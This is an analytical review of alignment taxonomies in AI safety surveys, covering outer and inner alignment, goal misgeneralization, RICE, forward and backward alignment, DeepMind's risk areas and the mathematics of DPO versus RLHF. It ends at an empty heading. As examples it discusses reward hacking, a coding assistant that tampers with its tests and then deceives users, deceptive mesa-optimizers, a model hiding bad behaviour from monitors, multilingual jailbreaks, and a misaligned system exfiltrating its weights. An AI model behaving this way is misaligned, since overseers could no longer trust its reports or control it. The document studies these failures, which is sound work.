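In their account, outer alignment is the choice of a loss or reward function that matches human values. They say this is hard because people have trouble defining their values, cultures disagree about them, and training needs a number where people have only a qualitative judgement. A good proxy for a value may also stop being a good one once a system optimizes for it (Goodhart's law). By their definition, RLHF is an outer alignment method. Inner alignment is the further task of making sure that training produces a system with the goals its designers set.

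Shen and colleagues complained that earlier reviews of language-model alignment concentrated on outer alignment and often overlooked inner alignment and interpretability. Their own survey gives all three a top-level heading, although by their account outer alignment had been researched extensively, while many proposals for the other two were still theoretical or only thought experiments. They deliberately included ideas that nobody had yet applied to language models. The parallel headings could therefore mislead readers into thinking that all three areas had a set of working methods in 2023.

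It's also odd to place interpretability beside outer and inner alignment. Those two concern gaps between objectives, whereas interpretability is a way of finding out what is happening inside a model. Researchers could use it to look for a mesa-objective, which would serve inner alignment, or to help people give better feedback, which would serve outer alignment.

A less obvious problem is the definition of alignment itself. Shen and colleagues define it as ensuring that a system's outer and inner objectives both align with human values. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had instead compared the inner objective with the base objective. The two definitions agree when the base objective is right, but they can differ on Carroll's cleaning robot, which is rewarded for collecting dirt. Suppose that, by luck, it learns the goal of a clean floor. Under the 2019 definition, this is a failure of inner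 alignment because the robot's goal differs from its reward. Under Shen and colleagues' definition, the inner objective is fine and only the reward is at fault. Shortly afterwards, however, they describe inner alignment as making behaviour match the specified training objective, which is close to the 2019 definition and would again count the robot as a failure.

### What people mean by inner alignment

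Ji and colleagues report the criticism that the split is ambiguous and that people understand it differently. They cite Lucas Perry, but the reference is to a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, in which Perry interviews one of the people who introduced the terms. *Levels of goals and alignment* gives a clearer example of the ambiguity. Its writer heard people discuss an example of inner misalignment and wondered how they had established that a mesa-optimizer was present. The writer learned only much later that they meant something else by "inner misalignment".

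Inner alignment has at least three meanings in use. The narrow one concerns the mesa-objective of a system that performs internal search. The broad one concerns any system whose skills carry over to new situations while its goal does not, which Hubinger would now call a failure of objective robustness. Daniel Ziegler used a third, according to a summary by Alex Turner. For Ziegler, outer alignment roughly meant being able to grade every training situation that the AI could understand, and inner alignment meant that the AI made an acceptable decision in every possible deployment situation. This last requirement does not involve goals, so a system could fail it through simple incompetence, which Hubinger's revision puts under capability robustness.

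The best reply is that ambiguous terms can still be useful once someone defines them properly, as Hubinger tried to do. His revision resolves some of the disputed cases. Deception, for example, is an inner alignment problem if the deceptive model is a mesa-optimizer and an objective robustness problem otherwise. But the revision did not settle how people used the terms. Nearly three years later, Shen and colleagues described inner alignment without requiring internal search. Ji and colleagues also use the broad meaning when they describe inner alignment as consistency between the task specification and the specification reflected in the system's behaviour.

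Even the narrow definition is somewhat inexact. When a commenter asked Hubinger whether humans count as mesa-optimizers, he said they probably do but are not a central example, although the 2019 paper had used human brains to explain the idea. He probably wouldn't count a collection of habits that reliably leads to some unusual result, unless the habits guided a planning process. Applying the narrow definition to a large neural network would therefore require detailed knowledge of its internal workings and a judgement about how much planning is enough.

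### Sorting failures by their cause

Some researchers tried to avoid the question of internal search by classifying failures by their cause. Ji and colleagues report that in 2022 Krakovna, and separately Di Langosco and colleagues, proposed replacing the disputed terms with goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization. A failure is goal misspecification if the training signal was wrong, and goal misgeneralization if the signal was right but the system still learned a different goal. Ji and colleagues adopted a similar pair for the training half of their scheme.

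A misspecified goal usually leads to reward hacking, but the fault need not lie in the reward formula. Ji and colleagues mention that a bug in a simulator can have the same effect. They treat reward tampering, in which the system interferes with the process that produces the reward, as a special case of reward hacking. A system that learns from human supervisors could do this by giving answers that the supervisors find hard to understand and judge.

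CoinRun is the standard example of goal misgeneralization because the failure is easy to diagnose. Anyone can run the game and see the agent miss the reward by going past the coin, without knowing whether the agent performs an internal search. The behaviour alone does not show that the agent has a mesa-objective, so this is a failure of inner alignment only in the broad sense of the term, but it is clearly a case of goal misgeneralization.

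The diagnosis can be much harder for a chat assistant. Ji and colleagues give the example of a language model that is trained to be helpful, honest and harmless but sometimes gives a detailed answer to a harmful request. Such an answer would seem to deserve a low reward, so this may be goal misgeneralization, where the model learned to be helpful in a way that does not stop at dangerous requests. But perhaps the people who labelled the training data had an incentive to give high ratings to answers they found more helpful. The harmful answer would then earn a high reward, and the model would be reward hacking by exploiting a flaw in the reward signal.

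In CoinRun, we can tell whether a failure is outer or inner by checking the reward. In RLHF, there are several things we could check when a model gives a harmful answer. The developers' instructions to the labellers may prohibit the answer, the labellers may have approved similar answers anyway, and the reward model may score this one high or low. Hubinger and colleagues treat the reward model as the base objective in systems of this kind. By that standard, the harmful answer is an outer alignment failure if it scores high and an inner alignment failure, in the broad sense, if it scores low.

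This rule gives a definite answer, but it can be misleading about the cause of a failure. Suppose the labellers rated every answer correctly, but the reward model then gave a high score to a harmful answer of a kind none of them had seen. For the assistant, the training objective was wrong, so this is an outer failure. But the reward model learned from correct labels and generalized badly, as in goal misgeneralization. Developers who looked for more careful labellers would be fixing the wrong problem, and would probably do better to collect ratings for a wider range of answers.

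An outer alignment failure can also lead to an inner one. Imagine a coding assistant whose work is graded by faulty tests. It learns to tamper with the tests because this earns a high reward, and then it starts to deceive users in ordinary conversations, where deception earns nothing. The tampering is reward hacking, which an engineer could prevent by repairing the tests, but the deception comes from how the model generalized from what it learned. A survey that assigns each incident a single cause would miss one of the two here. Classifying each step separately would be better, though this requires much more knowledge of the training than most descriptions of AI failures provide.

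The order of causes also affects the choice of remedy. Fixing the tests would be a natural first step, since it might prevent the deception too. But if the assistant had already learned to deceive, this might not be enough, because removing a bad reward does not by itself remove what the model learned from it.

### Does alignment need both halves?

Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, thinks the split would encourage researchers to solve problems they don't need to solve, even if everyone agreed on the definitions. He criticizes a plan in which researchers first find an objective that captures what people want so well that a very intelligent system could safely optimize for it. They then train the system on this objective and make sure it becomes the system's only goal.

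Turner's main example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. If we train it to care about how many diamonds a grader expects from its plans, it will care about the grader's verdict instead of diamonds, so it will have a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates. Turner is 95% confident that graders for real tasks will have weaknesses of this kind, because the number of possible plans is vast and the system looking for mistakes may be superintelligent. Making the grader harder to fool means working against a system that we trained to fool it. He would prefer to build a system that values diamonds themselves.

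He also argues that a training signal does not have to describe the desired goal, just as a chisel does not have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. "Lift your paws" would be a mistake as an outer objective, because the trainer doesn't particularly want a dog with raised paws, but rewarding it helps to produce the behaviour that the trainer does want.

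Turner's other main argument is based on people, who do not generally try to maximize their own reward even though their brains have circuits that produce it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximizing his reward. Turner also cites a woman who had an electrode implanted in her brain to relieve chronic pain, and who found stimulating it so pleasurable that she neglected her family and hygiene to continue. He infers that human values are inner alignment failures relative to the brain's reward system, and that this is a good thing. Insisting on perfect inner alignment would rule out the only process known to have produced human values.

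Turner estimates that the argument about people provides only about one bit of evidence against the split, which would double the odds against it. Human values show that a learner can acquire decent goals without adopting its reward as its goal, but not that developers could reliably make this happen in a machine whose architecture and training differ so much from ours.

The argument about graders is stronger, but it applies best to the most demanding version of the plan. Paul Christiano, who described the two-step strategy in an interview that Turner quotes, later told Turner that the reward would not have to capture human interests exactly. It would need to match them in the situations the agent could reach, closely enough that the agent could not predict where the two would differ. This requirement is still difficult to meet when the agent is very capable, but it is much weaker than requiring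 a grader that no conceivable plan could fool.

Hubinger also gave Turner a weaker version. Suppose developers want an agent that cares about gold coins, and they reward it for reaching them in mazes. A fake video might easily fool their reward process, but this would not matter if training had produced an agent that wanted the coins, since it would have no interest in fooling anyone. In practice, Hubinger would expect the developers to need more reward data to rule out an agent that also likes silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception. Turner objects much less to this version and thinks it is compatible with some of his own ideas about how values form.

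The split can also be defended on practical grounds, because developers can write and change a reward function but have far less control over what a network learns from it. Turner accepts this and agrees that it makes sense to reward winning in chess, but he doubts that the same approach will suit tasks where nobody can write down what winning means. His essay deliberately offers no complete alternative, so readers are comparing a plan with known problems to a research direction whose problems are mostly still unknown. A reviewer of the essay agreed that training shapes a network without directly setting its goal, but thought this made alignment harder because it gives developers even less control over the result.

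Hubinger now holds something like Turner's position on one important point. He has said that probably the biggest mistake in the original terminology is that it assumes one right way to build an aligned model, which is to find an aligned loss function and then produce a model that optimizes for it. He now prefers what he calls training stories. A training story has a training goal, which describes how the desired model would work internally, and a training rationale, which explains why the training would produce that model and not another. Developers could write one for a model that never adopts its loss function as a goal.

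Despite Turner's objection, we can still use outer and inner alignment to describe what went wrong with a particular system, and he says he does not object equally to every version of the split. The objection is a bigger problem for a survey that uses the two terms to classify remedies. Adversarial training, for example, looks like a method for inner alignment because it is meant to make good behaviour hold up in new situations. Turner imagines an AI that cares about people and leaves its laboratory without permission because it believes someone outside is dying. Penalizing it for leaving may make it more obedient, but may also make it care less about people in danger. To judge the method, we would need to know what the AI learned, and listing the method under inner alignment does not help us find out.

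## How much of AI safety do surveys count as alignment?

Outer and inner alignment both concern the goals a system ends up with, but much safety work concerns something else. A company may test a finished model for dangerous abilities, monitor for customers who try to misuse it, or protect its weights against theft, and a government may require all of this by law. Surveys disagree about whether such work is part of alignment.

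Hendrycks and colleagues divide machine learning safety into four parts, including alignment and robustness. Ji and colleagues count robustness among the properties that make a system aligned, and they include regulation in alignment too. These differences are mostly in labels, but they matter when a system does exactly what its user wants and the user wants to hurt people, because a very broad definition of alignment makes that danger hard to describe.

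### Alignment as one problem of four

Hendrycks and colleagues define their subject as machine learning research that aims to make the technology's adoption more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare but extreme events. They list four problems: withstanding hazards (robustness), identifying hazards (monitoring), steering systems (alignment) and reducing hazards in the wider setting where people use a system (systemic safety).

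Robustness covers both accidents and attacks. A self-driving car has to recognize a tilted stop sign but ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. One criticism of research on attacks is that it concentrates on very small changes to an input, when a real attacker has no reason to accept that limit. For example, malware doesn't have to resemble a harmless program to evade a detector.

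Monitoring is a more mixed category. It includes detecting unusual inputs and malicious users, and making a model's stated confidence accurate, so that it rains on 70% of the occasions when the model gives a 70% chance of rain. It also includes honesty, because operators rely on a model's answers when they decide whether to override it. Finally, it includes searching for hidden functions. For example, someone might tamper with a facial recognition system so that it opens a door to anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

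This puts much of the work on deception in the monitoring category, although Hubinger and colleagues had treated deception as the most worrying failure of inner alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an advanced system might learn to deceive people because doing so helps it win their approval. They compare this with Volkswagen's cars, which bypassed emissions monitors, and conclude that researchers need better ways to inspect models.

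That leaves alignment with problems about objectives. People find it hard to specify what they value, and even a well-specified value can be hard to optimize. For instance, short-term and long-term wellbeing often conflict, so developers would have to judge a system over long periods and couldn't test it quickly. An approximate objective may also fail when a system optimizes it, or have unwanted side effects. The category extends into moral philosophy too, since it includes correcting our objectives as our ethical views change. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building systems that can philosophize at an expert level to help with this.

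The four problems in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" overlap somewhat. The paper places proxy gaming, its name for reward hacking, under alignment, but says progress on it will probably depend on robustness and monitoring. Training against a learned reward pushes a system to find cases that the reward model overrates, much as an attacker looks for images that a classifier gets wrong. Developers therefore need reward models that can withstand attack and monitors that can catch a system that earns approval by deceiving people.

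Failures in which a system pursues the wrong goal also fall under both robustness and alignment. Robustness covers a digital assistant that can pay for a flight but books one to the wrong destination, while alignment covers a system whose intermediate goals displace its main one.

The four headings leave out governance. Hendrycks and colleagues say that policy work will be integral to safe deployment, but they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers and wrote for them. Even systemic safety consists of technical projects, such as using machine learning to patch insecure code or to forecast events for decision-makers.

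*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses the same four headings, naming systemic safety, monitoring, robustness and alignment as the main approaches to making AI safe and secure. It also discusses alignment separately, under another hard problem that concerns harmful emergent goals. It therefore treats alignment both as an approach to safety and as a problem at the same level as safety.

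### The four objectives of Ji and colleagues

Ji and colleagues start from the properties that an aligned system should have, which they abbreviate as RICE:

- Robustness means that the system works reliably in varied conditions and under attack. Its objective has to stay correct, as well as its skills. A chatbot that refuses harmful requests until someone finds the right wording (a "jailbreak") is not robust.
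- Interpretability means that people can understand the system's reasoning and intentions, either because it is honest about them or because researchers have tools for looking inside it.
- Controllability means that people can direct the system, correct it and shut it down.
- Ethicality means that the system respects moral and social norms, for instance by not showing bias against particular groups.

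They describe these as intermediate objectives that serve alignment. They deliberately made the list broader than the helpful, honest and harmless standard, which they think focuses on a narrow idea of safety. In particular, they wanted to add robustness and controllability.

Surveys can classify a topic differently even when they agree on why it matters. Hendrycks and colleagues put honesty under monitoring, which they treat as separate from alignment, while Ji and colleagues put it under interpretability, which they treat as part of alignment. Both groups value it for much the same reason, which is that people can't supervise a system that misleads them about itself.

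### Forward and backward alignment

RICE describes the desired system but not how to build one, so Ji and colleagues use a separate scheme to sort research into forward and backward alignment, each with two areas. Forward alignment means training a system to be aligned, while backward alignment means checking whether it is aligned in practice and governing its development and use.

Forward alignment consists of learning from feedback, which takes the inputs as given, and learning under distribution shift, which deals with inputs that change. Research on learning from feedback, including RLHF and scalable oversight, is about how people should judge and correct the system's behaviour. The feedback may be a label, a numerical reward, a demonstration or a comparison between outputs.

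Each kind of feedback loses some information. Ji and colleagues repeat an example from Casper and colleagues about comparisons. Action A is always worth 1, while action B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and nothing in the other 60%. If a person compares the results many times, A will win 60% of the comparisons, so a system that learns from them will favour A, even though B is worth 4 on average. The system may therefore learn to choose the worse action even if the person answers every comparison correctly.

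Research on distribution shift examines whether good behaviour lasts when the inputs differ from those in training. It concerns the system's alignment, not just its skills, so CoinRun is a typical case. Sometimes the system causes the shift itself. A recommender system, for example, may change its users' tastes and therefore the data it later receives.

Engineers can respond by changing the training algorithm or by widening the training data. Adversarial training and cooperative training both widen the data. Cooperative training adds situations with other agents, because a system that behaves well alone may not behave well in a group.

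Backward alignment consists of assurance and governance. Assurance means gathering evidence about a system's alignment through safety tests, red teaming, interpretability research and attempts to verify its values. Governance includes government regulation, developers' own rules, third-party audits, international coordination and decisions about whether to release very capable models openly. Ji and colleagues include governance because the real world is too complex for tests alone to give full confidence in how a system will behave.

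Forward and backward alignment form a cycle. It begins with "alignment requirements", a working specification of the properties developers want, the settings in which they want them, and how to measure them. Forward alignment trains a system using these requirements. Backward alignment examines the system and revises the requirements, which then guide the next round of training.

Suppose developers require a chatbot to refuse to help people make weapons, and it passes a test given only in English. A red team then finds that it will help if someone asks in another language. The developers can add that language to the requirement, retrain the model and repeat the test. An outside auditor might later find that the new test is still too easy, and the developers would then change the requirement again.

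The word "backward" is a little misleading, because Ji and colleagues expect assurance and governance to continue throughout a system's life, including before and during training. The split also classifies purposes better than techniques, because some techniques fit either half. Red teaming, for example, can produce evidence for an auditor or examples for adversarial training.

### What the scheme gains over outer and inner

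Ji and colleagues wanted a less ambiguous way to divide alignment than into outer and inner, with areas that match practices at particular stages of a system's life, point to specific research directions and stay current as the field develops. Learning from feedback roughly replaces outer alignment, and learning under distribution shift roughly replaces inner alignment. Assurance and governance have no counterpart in the outer/inner division, so including them broadens what counts as alignment.

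This division makes research papers easier to sort, because it is usually easier to tell whether a paper deals with feedback or new inputs than whether a network has a mesa-objective. It helps less with diagnosing failures. For example, a reward model trained on correct labels may misjudge an unfamiliar answer and give the assistant bad feedback. This failure still fits under both headings, because a distribution shift caused the bad feedback.

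The research areas correspond even more loosely to the RICE objectives. RLHF and debate belong to the same area, but in the survey's chart RLHF primarily serves controllability and ethicality and secondarily robustness, while debate primarily serves controllability and secondarily interpretability. Interpretability is both a RICE objective and a research direction within assurance, so "work on interpretability" could mean making a system honest about its reasoning or building tools to inspect it. The chart also lists every form of governance as serving all four objectives equally, so it can't be used to choose between, say, a law and an audit.

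Shorter versions don't always keep the whole structure. The forum post announcing the survey, *AI Alignment A Comprehensive Survey*, lists the four research areas but not the forward and backward halves or RICE. One reader who liked the survey called it "a grab bag of things". *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, a Chinese-language overview by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024), again begins with four objectives.

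### Changing uses of "backward"

Other researchers have adopted these terms but often changed their meaning. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes backward alignment as monitoring, adversarial evaluation and governance controls that limit harm even when a system is imperfectly aligned. Ji and colleagues intended backward alignment mainly to check whether a system is aligned and to improve it. The newer description also includes measures for coping with a system that isn't aligned, and it seems odd to call these alignment.

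*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) changes the meaning of forward and backward alignment more. It defines forward alignment as alignment during training and before deployment, and backward alignment as changing a trained model's parameters during or after deployment. A red-team test changes no parameters, so it would not count as backward alignment under this definition, though Ji and colleagues treat it as a typical part of assurance. The definition also fits awkwardly with one of the paper's own examples of backward alignment, enforcing rules on a language model through decoding, the process of choosing its output text. Developers can normally do this without changing the model's parameters.

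*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also applies the term "backward alignment" to redesigning the reward itself. It proposes separating the learned reward from the system that uses it, so that different institutions can build, certify and reuse rewards for fields such as medicine or law. The paper says this turns backward alignment from passive evaluation into an engineering practice, and describes part of its framework as a way to implement RICE's technical objectives. Ji and colleagues' survey, however, treats a learned reward as a stand-in for people's feedback and places it under forward alignment.

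Readers who see the term "backward alignment" therefore have to check whether it refers to tests, rules, changes to a deployed model or an inspectable reward. The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" also had more than one meaning, and giving the areas more practical names has not prevented the confusion.

### Sorting by who means harm

Researchers at a laboratory have to decide which dangers to work on, so they may start from risks instead of desirable properties. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers only harms severe enough to affect humanity significantly, and groups them into four areas:

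- Misuse is harm that a user deliberately has the system cause, against the developer's wishes.
- Misalignment is harm that the system knowingly causes, against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes are harms that the system causes without realizing it.
- Structural risks are harms from interactions among people, organizations or systems, which nobody could have prevented by changing just one of them.

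The areas are meant to group dangers that have similar remedies. In misuse the adversary is the user, in misalignment it is the AI, and in mistakes there is no adversary. An example of a mistake is an AI running a power grid that might burn out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The distinction between mistakes and misalignment resembles Christiano's between incompetence and misalignment.

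DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that their definition of misalignment covers only some of the problems that other writers have put under alignment. They would classify most of the failures that Critch and Krueger feared among many people and many AI systems as structural risks instead. But their definition uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias that works like an instinct and even a model that training has convinced that some harmful action is good. To tell misalignment from a mistake, an investigator would have to work out what the model knew in this broad sense, which may be hard to do from an accident alone.

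*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It sets aside mistakes because, it says, ordinary engineering practices such as testing should greatly reduce them, and structural risks because these often require new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily create. This is a sensible way to limit a company's technical plan, though the paper describes structural risks as a much bigger category.

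Much of what Ji and colleagues count as alignment is now divided between defences against misuse and defences against misalignment. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests protects against misuse, while using better oversight to train a model that doesn't pursue its own goals protects against misalignment. Developers could use RLHF for both. Ji and colleagues put tests for dangerous capabilities under assurance, but in the newer division these tests mainly show whether defences against misuse are necessary. Monitoring is used against both problems. Developers look for dangerous users, and they also monitor the model itself as an untrusted insider, an idea from computer security.

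| Topic | Hendrycks and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | Monitoring, beside alignment | Part of interpretability, an objective of alignment | Misalignment, if the model knows its answer is false |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Robustness, beside alignment | Part of robustness, an objective of alignment | Mainly misuse |
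| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Monitoring, beside alignment | Assurance, within alignment | Mainly misuse |
| A user who wants help with an attack | Monitoring, beside alignment | On the boundary of alignment | Misuse |
| Competition that leads developers to neglect safety | A reason for safety research, but not one of the four problems | On the boundary of alignment | Structural risk |
| Government regulation | Necessary, but outside the four problems | Governance, within alignment | A necessary complement to the technical plan |

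DeepMind's researchers say that their risk areas can overlap and don't cover every risk. In their example, a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the company, which combines misalignment with misuse. A more ordinary case also fits both definitions. If a user asks a model to attack a hospital's computers and the model complies, knowing that its developer forbids this, the user has misused the model and the model has knowingly caused harm against the developer's intent. Classifying the case by who had the bad intent would probably make it misuse, but a model that reliably followed its developer's wishes would have refused.

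Official documents tend to use "safety" as the name for the whole field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers alignment research as one of several topics, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* separates risk assessment from the development of trustworthy systems. Ji and colleagues would count much of that risk assessment as alignment, under the category of assurance.

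### A wide category or a narrow one?

One good reason to define alignment broadly is that a deceptive model and an aligned one might behave identically in training, so developers need tests and rules that make someone act on the results. A team that treats testing and enforcement as a separate subject might train a model carefully and release it without learning much about it. Hendrycks and colleagues' account of proxy gaming also supports the broad definition, because they classify proxy gaming as an alignment problem but need robustness and monitoring to solve it.

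However, the wide definition makes it awkward to talk about a system that is both aligned and dangerous. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AGI would pose catastrophic risks, but that aligned AGI would also create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people. A system that follows its user's instructions more faithfully will also follow a terrorist's more faithfully, unless something else stops it. They think an approach to alignment could in principle avoid adding to the risk of misuse, but that many current techniques and their foreseeable improvements plausibly increase it.

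To reduce that risk, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend robustness, methods for controlling AI systems and, especially, good governance. This advice is clear if alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals that people give it. Ji and colleagues count robustness and governance as parts of alignment, so in their terms the advice implies that one part of alignment can increase a danger that other parts reduce. Describing the problem this way is consistent, but it hides the choice that developers face.

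Ji and colleagues run into this difficulty with malicious use. They note that it might not be a failure of alignment, since the system does what its user intends, but they also describe it as alignment with a badly motivated individual and not with universally held human values. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they rely on different ideas of whom the system should be aligned with, and a list of four properties isn't enough to settle that. Ji and colleagues concede that the boundary between alignment and safety has become increasingly blurred.

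Developers also have a practical reason to keep checking separate from training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that they may want to avoid using a monitor as a training signal, because the system could learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of giving it up. In Ji and colleagues' cycle, the results of assurance guide the next round of training. This can work well when a test reveals a gap in the requirements, as with the chatbot that had learned to refuse only in English. But if developers repeatedly train a model to pass the same test, a good result may eventually show only that the model has learned the test. Ji and colleagues' scheme doesn't require this, but defining assurance as a stage of alignment does little to remind developers that some tests are more useful if the model never trains on them.

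A similar concern applies to combining defences. People who hope that one safeguard will work when another fails need to know whether both could fail for the same reason, which is the question in the subtitle of *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. The paper examines only certain forward methods and leaves out safety evaluations and work on distribution shift, but it calls the omitted approaches promising additions to a layered defence because they differ from those it examines. If we call all of these alignment, we could easily overlook that difference. Separate names don't prove that the defences are independent, though, since a model that can deceive its trainers may also deceive its monitors.

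The narrow category seems better, mainly because "safety" already names the wide one. If "alignment" also covers tests, security and regulation, we need another word for whether a system is trying to do what it should. The narrow category may lead people to treat robustness and governance as optional, but a survey can avoid this by giving them headings of the same rank as alignment. Calling Ji and colleagues' cycle a safety process would lose nothing, since developers would still have to train the system, test it, revise their requirements and answer to someone outside the company.

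## How do surveys of language-model alignment sort the training methods?

Hendrycks and colleagues treated alignment as one of four safety problems. Many surveys of language models define it even more narrowly, as the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. These surveys cover many of the same methods, but some sort them by algorithm, others by source of feedback and, most recently, by the kind of game that training resembles.

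Surveys most often divide the methods into reinforcement learning and direct optimization, which trains a model on people's comparisons of answers without first building a separate reward model. The distinction is weaker than it looks, because both families lead to the same model under ideal conditions, and much of the practical difference depends on whether the model trains on answers it generates during training, which either family can do.

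### Stages, algorithms and feedback

Three different researchers named Wang have led surveys of these methods, so second authors' names help to tell them apart. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human*, follow the order of a developer's work, from collecting data through training to evaluation. They describe four kinds of training:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers
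- online preference training, such as RLHF, in which a reward model judges answers that the model produces as it trains
- offline preference training, in which the model learns from existing answers, either by ranking them or by reading feedback such as "good" or "bad" beside them
- parameter-efficient training, which changes only a small set of weights

The last kind doesn't belong with the others, since a developer could combine it with any of them. The online group also includes methods other than reinforcement learning, such as RAFT, in which a reward model picks the language model's best answers and the language model then learns to imitate them.

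In their 2024 conference survey, Wang, Duan and colleagues sort training methods by algorithm. They put direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, under supervised fine-tuning. They acknowledge that DPO models human preferences and represents a reward implicitly, but they count it as imitation because it trains the model directly on example answers.

*A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compares 33 methods in a table, using 13 questions about the reward model, feedback, reinforcement learning and optimization, rather than giving each method one heading. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, differs from DPO on only two questions: whether the reward model is explicit, and whether the current model produces the training answers. SimPO, another direct method, differs from DPO on seven, although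 five of those are blanks in SimPO's row. The questions aren't equally important, so these counts don't measure similarity, but they suggest that direct methods can differ from one another at least as much as DPO differs from RLHF.

The surveys also disagree on what "online" means. Wang, Zhong and colleagues treat RLHF as the standard online method. Wang, Bi and colleagues classify InstructGPT as offline, because they reserve "online" for training that keeps gathering new preference judgements. They use "on-policy" for training on answers from the current model.

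Other surveys start from the feedback. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback by source and format, then covers how researchers model it and what objectives they use it for. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) breaks every method into a model, data, feedback and an algorithm. Under a scheme like this, replacing human labels with AI labels changes the feedback but not necessarily the algorithm. In Wang, Bi and colleagues' table, Anthropic's training on AI feedback differs from InstructGPT on only one question.

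Later surveys disagreed even more about DPO. *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLMs* (2024) and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) both cover DPO as part of their subject, while Naseem (2025) describes it as an alternative to reinforcement learning. Wang, Bi and colleagues' survey was retitled *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) in a later version that includes work from 2025.

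| Survey | Where DPO goes |
|---|---|
| Wang, Zhong and colleagues | Offline preference training, as a ranking method |
| Wang, Duan and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning, as imitation |
| Wang, Bi and colleagues | Implicit reward model, off-policy |
| *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLMs* | Within reinforcement learning, but apart from methods with a reward model |
| *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* | Reinforcement learning, as an advanced strategy |
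| Naseem | Supervised learning, free of reinforcement learning |
| Wang, Ramnath and colleagues | RLHF, as an offline method |

### One objective, two ways to reach it

The mathematics explains why DPO can go under such different headings. RLHF usually tries to maximize

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer from the model π, and r is the reward. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from π_ref, and the positive number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

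To find the best policy, take a single prompt and write the objective as a sum over possible answers:

J = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Now define a second policy by multiplying the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/β):

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

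r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the reference policy cancels out:

J = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the model we choose. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The best policy is therefore π*.

Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time, the answers have rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 1. The best policy weights them by 0.5 × e and 0.5, so it gives the better answer 73% of the time. A model that always gave the better answer would get more reward, but its reward minus the penalty would be 0.31, compared with 0.62 for the best policy and 0.50 for the reference policy. If β were 0.5, the best policy would give the better answer 88% of the time. Wang, Bi and colleagues report that InstructGPT's developers suggested β values between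 0.01 and 0.02, at which a reward gap of 1 would make the better answer almost certain.

DPO uses the same equations in the opposite direction. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that Carroll used for choices between clips:

P(people prefer y_w to y_l) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Each reward can then give way to the expression in terms of π* and π_ref. The term β log Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears from the difference. This is convenient, because nobody can compute a sum over every possible answer. Putting the trained model π in place of π* and maximizing the probability of the choices that people actually made gives the DPO loss:

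L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)))]

In the example, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will prefer the better answer 73% of the time. If they do, DPO's loss is lowest when the language model gives that answer 73% of the time at β = 1, or 88% at β = 0.5. Reinforcement learning gives the same results.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that DPO implicitly optimizes the same objective as RLHF. For the two to share an optimum, however, several assumptions have to hold:

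- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- There are enough comparisons, and they connect all the answers the reference policy might give.
- The language model and the reward model can represent the exact solutions, and training finds them.
- Both methods use the same reference policy and the same β.

The second assumption is especially demanding. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and people compare only A with B, preferring A 73% of the time. If the correct reward is 1 for A and 0 for B and C, the best policy at β = 1 gives A 64% of the time, B 24% and C 12%. But a model that gives A 30%, B 11% and C 59% has almost the same ratio of A to B, and therefore almost the same DPO loss. The comparisons therefore don't rule out a model that mostly gives C, even though nobody judged it. A reward model would at least assign C a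 score, though the score might be wrong.

The first assumption can fail even for two answers. If every labeller prefers A, no finite reward gap fits the data perfectly, and minimizing the DPO loss pushes the probability of A towards 100% whatever β is. Wang, Duan and colleagues mention IPO, a variant that avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption to address this overfitting.

### Fresh answers and stored answers

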